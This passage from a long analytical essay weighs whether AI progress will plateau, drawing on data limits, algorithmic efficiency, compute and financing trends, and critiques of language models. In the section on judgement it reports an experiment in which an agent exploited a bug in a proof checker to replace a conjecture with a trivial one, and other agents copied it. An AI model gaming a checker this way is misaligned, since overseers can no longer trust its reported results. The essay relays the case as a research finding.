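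The point about budgets still holds, because it doesn't depend on a scaling law. RL was cheap to expand only while it was a small part of training, and that could not last. The point that costs are shifting towards those users pay at every use also holds, and Epoch accepts it for newly released abilities. Together, these points make a good case that each further gain from compute will cost more than it did in 2024 and 2025. They do not show that overall progress will slow, because better methods and data may make up the difference.

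### Will developers run out of text?

A shortage of text could turn diminishing returns into a ceiling for pre-training. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a law for limited data, with an exponent of about 0.095, so doubling the text cuts the error by about 6%. If the amount of text is fixed, making the model larger brings its error closer to the limit set by this law, but not below it.

How much training text a model needs depends on its design. The usual rule, from 2022, is about 20 tokens for each of a model's parameters, or weights. Many newer models are sparse, which means they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. They need less compute for the same result but more text. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a very sparse model might need 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations, which the essay considered feasible in 2026,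 would need 400 trillion tokens, compared with about 115 trillion under the 2022 rule.

The supply of text is smaller than that. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including a lot of low-quality text. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by spring 2025 held 36 to 40 trillion. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out towards the end of the decade. A participant in *How well does RL scale* puts the limit at training runs of 10^27 to 10^28 operations. Leading developers could reach that scale in 2026 or 2027, based on the essay's figures for computing hardware.

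Developers can put off a shortage of text for a while by training on the same text more than once. In experiments from 2023, training on the same text five times was nearly as good as having five times as much new text, and further passes were still somewhat useful up to the 15th. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would supply half of the 400 trillion. By 2028 or 2029, however, the largest run could need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes over 100 trillion. One critic notes that the experiments used fewer than a trillion tokens, and that a much larger collection may already contain many explanations of the same ideas in different words. But the quality of the text can matter more than whether it is new. In the same experiments, training twice on the half of a collection that most resembled Wikipedia gave better results than training once on all of it.

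Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. A strong model's worked solutions can teach a smaller one, as Epoch notes, but this mostly spreads existing abilities. To develop new ones, developers need a way to tell good output from bad, such as the automatic checks that RL already uses. With enough checkable problems, they can keep putting compute into RL after they run out of new text.

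RL removes the limit only if it creates new abilities as well as bringing out those the model gained in pre-training. *Slowdown After 2028* describes an early study that gave models many attempts at each problem. RL-trained models did better with a few attempts, but their base models overtook them after 8 to 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggests that RL had made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. Epoch, however, thinks RL has enabled models to do longer tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not have done before with any amount of inference. Models completed day-long tasks in 2026, which favours Epoch's view but does not settle the question, because base models were improving too. RL also helps less with skills that nobody can easily check.

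### How much can better algorithms offset?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are close to Genewein and colleagues' figure of about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers 231 models released from 2012 to 2023. Its result, as reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7-fold a year, with a range from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measured how fast open-weight models became cheaper to run at a fixed benchmark score, and also found roughly threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

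Other estimates are higher. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* surveys the field and estimates 6.3-fold, and according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, tenfold or more is possible. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. The paper looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute at the time, and finds that the compute required halves about every two months. This measures how much less compute later developers need to repeat what somebody has already done, and repeating it may be much easier than advancing the frontier.

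Epoch warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suspects that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, a shortage of good data would slow that progress.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on the growth of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains to two changes that help large models more than small ones: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was 6,930-fold, and all but a factor of about 2.6 depended on scale. That leaves about 9% a year for a developer whose compute does not grow. This qualifies Ord's remark that better algorithms reduce the cost of AI without improving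 the way it scales, because an improvement that helps more at larger scale makes each further increase in compute more productive.

The table uses Kaplan and colleagues' exponent to show how long it would take to halve the error in predicting text at different growth rates, if the law continues to hold. It starts from the rates that Ord uses, 4-fold a year for compute and 3-fold for algorithms. The slower rate for compute, 1.4-fold a year, is the estimate in *Slowdown After 2028* for growth if spending stops rising and compute increases only because hardware gets cheaper.

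| Growth in compute per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Years to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 5.6 |
| 1.4× | 3× | 9.7 |
| 1.4× | 1.09× | 33 |

The last row is a worst case, because compute would still grow a little and some of the gains that depend on scale would continue. If algorithms keep improving at the usual rate, the end of rapid compute growth would slow pre-training progress to a little over half its former pace. If most of the gains from algorithms depend on scale, progress would be much closer to a plateau.

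## Can the supply of compute keep growing?

The world's supply of compute can probably keep growing quickly for several more years, but the leading laboratories' compute cannot keep growing faster than that supply. It has done so because the laboratories have taken a growing share of the world's AI chips, and that share cannot exceed 100%. Any resulting plateau would set in gradually.

### How fast is compute growing?

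The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, during the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold.

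Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not yet contributed to the company's reported sales in July. Google's chips showed no lull. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026.

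Better use of chips also adds to the supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Chips, memory and power

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data. Advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic dies. They could therefore get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of other products, but getting more memory and packaging required new production lines.

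TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, increased its packaging capacity almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Epoch AI also found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025.

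Electric power is more of a local problem than a global one. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that AI data centres will use roughly 1–2% of the world's electricity by 2030. But a single large site can need more than a gigawatt, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces, and large American power stations have taken two to six years to build. Developers can reduce the power needed at any one site by spreading a training run across several. Power has not stopped single sites from growing, though. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

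Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer, and this will soon stop helping. Suppose that a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and fixes its chips and algorithms when training starts. A longer run uses more chip time but starts with older technology. For a run of T years, effective compute is proportional to

T · e^(−gT)

where g is the rate at which chips and algorithms improve. This is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold per dollar, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and should reach that length around 2027, though the 90% interval runs from 2025 to 2029. After that, fivefold growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

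### Larger projects take longer

Growth may also slow because larger projects take longer to plan and build, even if investors remain willing to pay. Epoch AI argued this in 2025, using the following estimates.

| A laboratory's spending on compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
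| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power station | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the lead time between planning a project and putting the resulting model into use. Investors do not know what a much larger model will earn, so they prefer to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the returns each time. As lead times grow, investors wait longer to learn whether the last step paid off, which delays their approval of the next one.

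OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. Epoch estimates that at that rate, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or about 2035 if lead times are longer.

Epoch acknowledged that builders might shorten lead times. xAI, for example, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Investors might also find ways to judge returns before a model is in use. Both would weaken the argument, and events in 2026 suggest that investors wait less than it assumes before committing more money. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The predicted slowdown has not yet reached the leading laboratories, but none of them is yet ordering enough chips to require new factories on its own,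 which is when the longest delays arise.

### A larger share of the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had as much computing power as about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is growth of about fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the working stock, and the five labs with the most computing power probably used less than half. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and older uses of AI, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

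Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world's stock instead grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with the latest figures for new capacity, their share reaches 80% in about three years.

After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world's stock of compute. For that stock to keep quadrupling each year, investment in AI chips and data centres would have to more than double annually, even though chips keep improving. This investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of gross world product, and three doublings would bring it to about 8%. Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It does not predict a sudden stop, because laboratories can keep developing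 models with a fixed amount of compute.

Individual training runs have more room to grow. *AI in 2030* estimated in 2025 that a leading run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it lasted, so developers could move compute from other work to training. But much of that other work is serving paying customers, who are also short of compute. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

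### How much would slower growth delay AI?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A measures the efficiency of algorithms. F converts effective compute, A · C, into a time horizon. In the second equation, which describes research on algorithms, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms improve.

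If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times that rate. When training and experimental compute grow together, this gives

growth of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Growth here means growth in the logarithm, so a fall from fourfold to twofold a year counts as a halving. Both compute and time horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the time horizon.

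They checked this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share the same training methods. Time horizons rose with training compute roughly as the theoretical model requires, and they estimated ε at about 0.45. With unchanged algorithms, ten times the training compute would therefore lengthen the time horizon about 2.8-fold. Returns seemed to fall somewhat among the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

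The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching the same horizon at 80% success would take seven years longer than without the slowdown. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown starts. If the falling returns are real, the delays are much longer. For example, a one-week horizon at 50% success would be delayed by seven years rather than two.

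The most questionable assumption is that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, not the number or ability of researchers. This assumption rules out a takeoff in which AI researchers improve AI without more chips. Including human researchers in the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%. But AI could add research labour far faster than companies can hire people.

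The record since 2025 also casts doubt on strict proportionality. Doubling every 129 days is about 1.65 times as fast as doubling every seven months, and there is no sign that compute growth sped up by nearly as much. Better training methods, including RL, probably account for some of the difference.

The delay would be a different size on the faster trend, in which the time horizon doubles every 129 days. Starting from METR's uncertain estimate of about 17 hours in April 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in about 14 months. If compute growth had halved that April, it would take 28 months under the model's rule. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take nearly five years instead of about two and a half. These delays would be serious, but they would not amount to a plateau.

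### Can the money keep up?

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle build much of the world's AI infrastructure. FactSet (2026) expected their combined capital spending to exceed $690 billion in the 2026 fiscal year. That spending has been growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has grown about 23%. Epoch AI calculated that, on these trends, spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeds its cash flow, but Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

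These companies now need outside money to keep expanding at this rate. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. All five remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. The debt the expansion depends on is hard to measure because, according to Chicago Booth, separate companies hold much of it outside the technology firms' own accounts.

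Lenders and shareholders will expect AI to earn enough to repay them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Growth then slowed. Bloomberg Opinion reported that Anthropic told investors its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, about 50% more than in the second quarter. Its revenue had grown 140% in a quarter earlier in the year.

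Anthropic's revenue is still keeping up with its spending on compute. Revenue growth of 50% a quarter is about fivefold a year, while compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about 60% of its revenue. If revenue growth fell below about 41% a quarter, revenue would grow more slowly than compute spending does now, and Anthropic would eventually have to borrow more, raise more from shareholders or slow the growth of its compute spending.

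There are reasons to expect slower growth in compute. In a September survey of 200 companies, cheaper open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business AI use, up from 23% a year earlier. Microsoft and Meta have also reduced their internal use of Anthropic's models. Bloomberg Opinion contrasts AI laboratories' revenue with the $1.3 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to spend on computing infrastructure by the end of 2030.

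So far, lenders have covered the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt funding an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of that pays for Google-designed chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

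Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The other $15 billion or so pays for data centres that several developers are building in parallel at five sites. Google is covering part of the risk. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

That conclusion is sound for the near term, but it depends on the suppliers' finances as well as the laboratories'. Broadcom and Google support the loans because they profit from selling and using the chips. If demand for AI fell sharply, they would have to cover losses just as their own AI business weakened. This example also involves the laboratory with the fastest-growing revenue, and lenders may be less willing to fund others.

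### What would happen if investment fell?

A fall in share prices would not necessarily reduce investment in compute. The writer Benjamin Todd notes that large technology companies have other steady sources of income, though he adds that this income protects them less now that they fund more of the expansion with debt. If investment did fall and stayed low, he expects AI progress would slow a lot, but perhaps only after a couple of years, because past investment has already paid for further growth.

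The world's stock of compute would also keep growing as long as companies bought new chips. The table shows how much larger the stock would be after a change in spending. It assumes additions to the stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year, chips deliver 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year, and none wear out.

| Spending on chips | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
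| Keeps growing as before | 2.5× | 6.3× | 15.6× |
| Stays level | 2.1× | 3.5× | 5.5× |
| Halves and stays there | 1.5× | 2.3× | 3.2× |
| Stops | 1× | 1× | 1× |

If spending stopped completely, researchers could still improve algorithms on the existing chips. In Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, these improvements slow down when experimental compute is fixed. If β is 1 and algorithms had been improving threefold a year, they would improve about 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Progress would therefore remain substantial for about two years, then come much closer to a plateau. Laboratories might do better for a while by renting chips that other users had given up, if they could still afford them.

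A plateau in capabilities would not immediately cut off funding either. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for some time even if models stop improving, because many potential customers have yet to adopt AI. That revenue could pay for more compute.

A long slump in investment would weaken one of the main American advantages over China, whose labs already have to work with fewer chips. In December 2025, Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* argued that China could benefit from such a slump in the long term.

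## Do language models lack something that scale cannot supply?

Language models probably do lack something that scale cannot supply. Today's models do not keep learning after training, and they are weak at physical tasks and at work that is hard to check. Several prominent researchers conclude that a different kind of AI will have to replace them. But developers have already used memory, tools and more varied training to make up for part of what was missing, and some confident predictions of failure have been wrong.

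### Learning from experience

A language model's weights stop changing when its training ends. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, the model holds any new document or instruction in a window of text that disappears when the conversation ends. Developers cannot simply keep training the model while it is in use, because changing the weights to learn a new task can overwrite what they stored about old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

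Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers this a basic flaw. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, present their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. His company, Oak Lab, wants to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from human text.

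Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units to random values. But when he and his colleagues published it in 2024, they used it against a different problem, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new. Their networks were also far smaller than leading language models.

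In an October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also named continual learning as a missing ability and said he expected AI agents to need about another decade of work. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) quotes him calling the agents' output "slop" in that interview. By late December, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and could perhaps be ten times more powerful if he used the new tools properly. In May 2026, he joined Anthropic to use its Claude models to speed up pre-training research. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that he wrote in October that a few professionals were experiencing "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", while most still saw only a modest benefit.

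Karpathy's doubts about coding agents lasted about two months. His observation about continual learning still holds, since the agents that changed his mind also had frozen weights, but they became useful without the ability he had thought they needed.

### How memory changed the scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games test whether a model can learn from experience within a single task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model older than GPT-6 Astra, did badly at them at first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor results to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before its next move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

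OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model, but the benchmark's organisers later found a similar effect with Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, with a Provider Adapter harness, which has both features OpenAI used.

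| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's weights were frozen in all of these runs, so it learned the games by keeping a better record of them. With reasoning switched off, there should have been little reasoning to preserve, which suggests that much of the improvement came from remembering the game itself.

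The model also mattered. On the Standard harness, the best score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which exaggerates the improvement because the two scores come from different harnesses.

These results refute the claim that a model with frozen weights cannot learn from experience at all, but they are much weaker evidence that one could learn a job over several years. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and each one ends. A model doing a job would keep adding to its notes until it had to search or summarise them, and either step could lose an important detail.

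A model that updated its own weights could avoid this. In August 2026, Globes reported claims that Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had built a model that updates its weights as it reads. The claims came from outside the company, and Globes gave no test results.

### Learning from few examples

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to build an alternative to language models. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* uses driving to illustrate his case. A teenager can learn the basics in about 20 hours because they already know how objects move and what happens when a car hits a wall. An AI agent without that knowledge needs millions of miles of simulated driving.

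According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news article, Sutskever made a related argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, saying that one of the most basic problems with current models is that they generalise far worse than people. One could reply that evolution gave people a head start, as pre-training does for a model, but Sutskever argued in the interview that people also quickly learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for.

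ARC-AGI-3 measures one kind of learning speed by counting the actions a player takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected this measure to still distinguish people from AI even if AI solved the games. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

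That prediction was wrong, but the count leaves out everything Astra learned before the test. Developers could also have trained their models on similar games, since anyone can play 25 of them online. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. LeCun and Sutskever can still say that models need far more data than people do to become competent, but they can no longer infer from this that a trained model must be slow to learn something new.

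### A model of the physical world

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building world models, which predict what will happen next and what an action would change. He argues that language models cannot learn to do this well from text, and that data from cameras and robots is messier and much harder to predict than text. A program that tried to predict every pixel of a video would waste computation on details such as the movement of leaves. LeCun favours a design called V-JEPA, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows* (2026). V-JEPA hides part of a video and predicts a learned internal representation of the missing part, which can leave out such details.

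LeCun's statements in 2026 vary in strength. In March, The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quoted him as saying that generating code is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". In June, he took a position that is much easier to defend, saying that better language models could be one path but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). In July, Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reported that he was again explaining why he thinks language models are a dead end.

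LeCun has also argued that language models are unreliable because they write one token at a time and their errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance e of ruining the answer, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)^n

Suppose that e, the chance of an error in each token, is 0.1%. By the formula, a 500-token answer would be correct 61% of the time and a 9,000-token answer about 0.01% of the time. Yet DeepSeek's R1 became more accurate as its answers grew to that length. The formula fails because it assumes that any error makes the answer wrong, whereas a reasoning model can detect and correct its mistakes.

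One of LeCun's predictions about physical knowledge has failed too. In 2022, he said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023. ARC Prize also found that Astra built compact models of the games it played, with coordinates, rules and planned sequences of moves.

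LeCun's argument is strongest for tasks like controlling a robot in a kitchen, which is still much harder than describing a table or a puzzle. A test may come soon, since the researcher Ege Erdil predicts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that by next year AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and will beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop. Erdil is not an extreme optimist, as his median date for full automation is 2040.

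### Generalising beyond the training data

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a simple example of poor generalisation in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). A basic neural network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. When it receives an odd number, it still writes 0 at the end. It has learned each digit separately rather than the rule "copy the input". Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks.

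Current models copy unfamiliar numbers easily, so not all neural networks fail this way. Today's models have also produced results that their training text could not have contained. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check, and patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

But these successes come from mathematics and software, where developers have trained models hardest. Sutskever suspects that developers design RL tasks to resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on, and that the skills carry over poorly to other work. He compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than one who practises for 100. When Epoch AI tried several models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee,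 which fits Sutskever's view.

Genewein and colleagues discuss several weaknesses that may come from training on a fixed collection of data, including self-delusion. Suppose a model learns from recordings of an expert who knows which of two doors hides a prize and always opens the right one. The model learns that the prize is behind whichever door is opened. When it has to choose for itself, it guesses, and then takes its own guess as evidence that the prize is behind that door. Training in which the model acts and sees the results can correct this. Genewein and colleagues say these weaknesses have diminished somewhat in newer models, but they cannot tell whether that will continue.

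### Judgement when no answer can be checked

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, but it may take years to find out whether a company chose the right strategy or a scientist chose the right question. A model can therefore practise proofs millions of times while getting little useful feedback on its judgement.

Genewein and colleagues call a more general version of this the "evaluation problem". Improving AI beyond human level requires frequent, accurate feedback on general ability, but people cannot easily judge work that is better than their own. If the feedback is poor, progress may stall, or models may learn to exploit its faults, even in mathematics. They describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with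 a trivial one, and others quickly did the same. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott.

People cannot always supply what language models lack. Karpathy warned in October that thousands of agents working together produce more than people can review. He said mathematicians may need a long time to get through 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released.

Developers could let models write the tests and judge one another's work, though a judge may share the blind spots of the model it assesses. They could also reward models for real achievements, such as scientific discoveries, but these are rare and slow to confirm. Neither method has yet been proven to improve general ability. This gap fits the evidence from 2026 that AI has improved most where answers are easy to check.

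### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues credit their co-author Alexander Lerchner with the "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, that AI trained mainly on human writing may remain confined to human concepts. Such a model would receive ideas like force and causality ready-made and have no way to discover them from raw observations. On this view, AI has done so well on benchmarks because it has mastered what people already know how to define and check.

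Genewein and colleagues consider a hypothetical modern model trained on as many tokens as usual, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but nobody alive before Newton could have done so either. It took many generations of scientists, who built instruments and ran experiments. The thought experiment therefore compares a single model with a whole society, and the model could fail it while still matching any individual scientist. Genewein and colleagues themselves suggest that the barrier could hold a single AI system at about the level of AGI, which would limit superintelligence but not general capability. They add that large groups of such systems might go far beyond that level.

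Lerchner's own argument is more philosophical. He thinks computation alone cannot create new concepts, because only an agent with experience can connect symbols to physical reality. The practical concern doesn't depend on this. If AI has to form concepts from observation, it has to test them against the world, and a faster computer does not speed up a chemical reaction. This "embodied bottleneck", as Genewein and colleagues call it, would limit AI to the pace of experimental science, which is slower than the growth of compute but well above zero.

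### Additions to the method or a new one?

Genewein and colleagues see fairly broad agreement that today's approach, a model with frozen weights plus reasoning, retrieval and tools, will not be enough for AGI, but disagreement about how much has to change. They distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. Evolutions include better memory, continual learning and training in interactive environments, and many researchers are already working on them with the largest models. A shift would replace the model's basic design or the way it learns, for example with explicit world models, RL from the start of training or computers that work more like the brain.

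The case for evolving language models is that additions have often worked. Models can run programs for calculations they do badly and search stored documents for information they don't retain. Longer context also helps, although in the standard transformer each token attends to all earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation for that step. In newer designs, the computation grows only in proportion to the text. Varied training can also teach a model to adapt. Google DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a huge range of automatically generated tasks, and it learned to handle unfamiliar ones about as quickly as people do, though only in a simulated world.

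Memory and varied tasks quite directly address the first two gaps, learning from experience and learning from few examples. They do less for physical skill and least for judgement, because a longer memory does not provide feedback on whether a model's decision was good. A paradigm shift might help, but Genewein and colleagues consider such shifts almost impossible to predict.

### A dead end for language models is not a plateau

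AI progress could continue even if language models alone cannot reach AGI. LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton are all building alternatives, and investors are funding them. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research labs that were founded in two years and raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, so these figures are better evidence of effort than of success. Sutskever expects more data and compute to keep improving language models, but without the great leaps of the past decade, and he describes the present as a return to an "age of research".

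These criticisms would imply a plateau only if language models leveled off at the work they already do well and their replacement arrived late. Neither follows from a missing ability. A model that never learns to fold laundry could keep getting better at programming for years.

The second condition is quite plausible, though. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. Genewein and colleagues expect a paradigm shift mainly in response to the current approach hitting its ceiling, which would leave a gap while researchers developed the new one. LeCun says his own approach will not produce "a country of geniuses in a data center" next year. The gap could be shorter than the transformer's five years, since the data centres and the money already exist, and language models that fall short of AGI could help with the research.

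## Could AI that does AI research prevent a plateau?

AI that does AI research could delay a plateau, and it has probably already sped up progress at Anthropic. Whether it could prevent one is less clear, because nobody has shown that AI could sustain the pace of progress if compute and human effort stopped growing. The available estimates suggest that AI does not yet speed up its own development enough to do that, but that its effect is growing.

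### How the loop works

Recursive self-improvement works as a loop. AI systems write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the training method. Some of these changes make the software more efficient, so the same chips can train a better model or run more copies of it. The better model or extra copies then look for the next improvement. This loop can run much faster for software than for hardware, because a company can use a new model almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

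AI could do the work of far more researchers than AI companies employ today. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's tokens would equal the daily work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies, by comparison, employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's weaker models.

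### When the loop fades and when it accelerates

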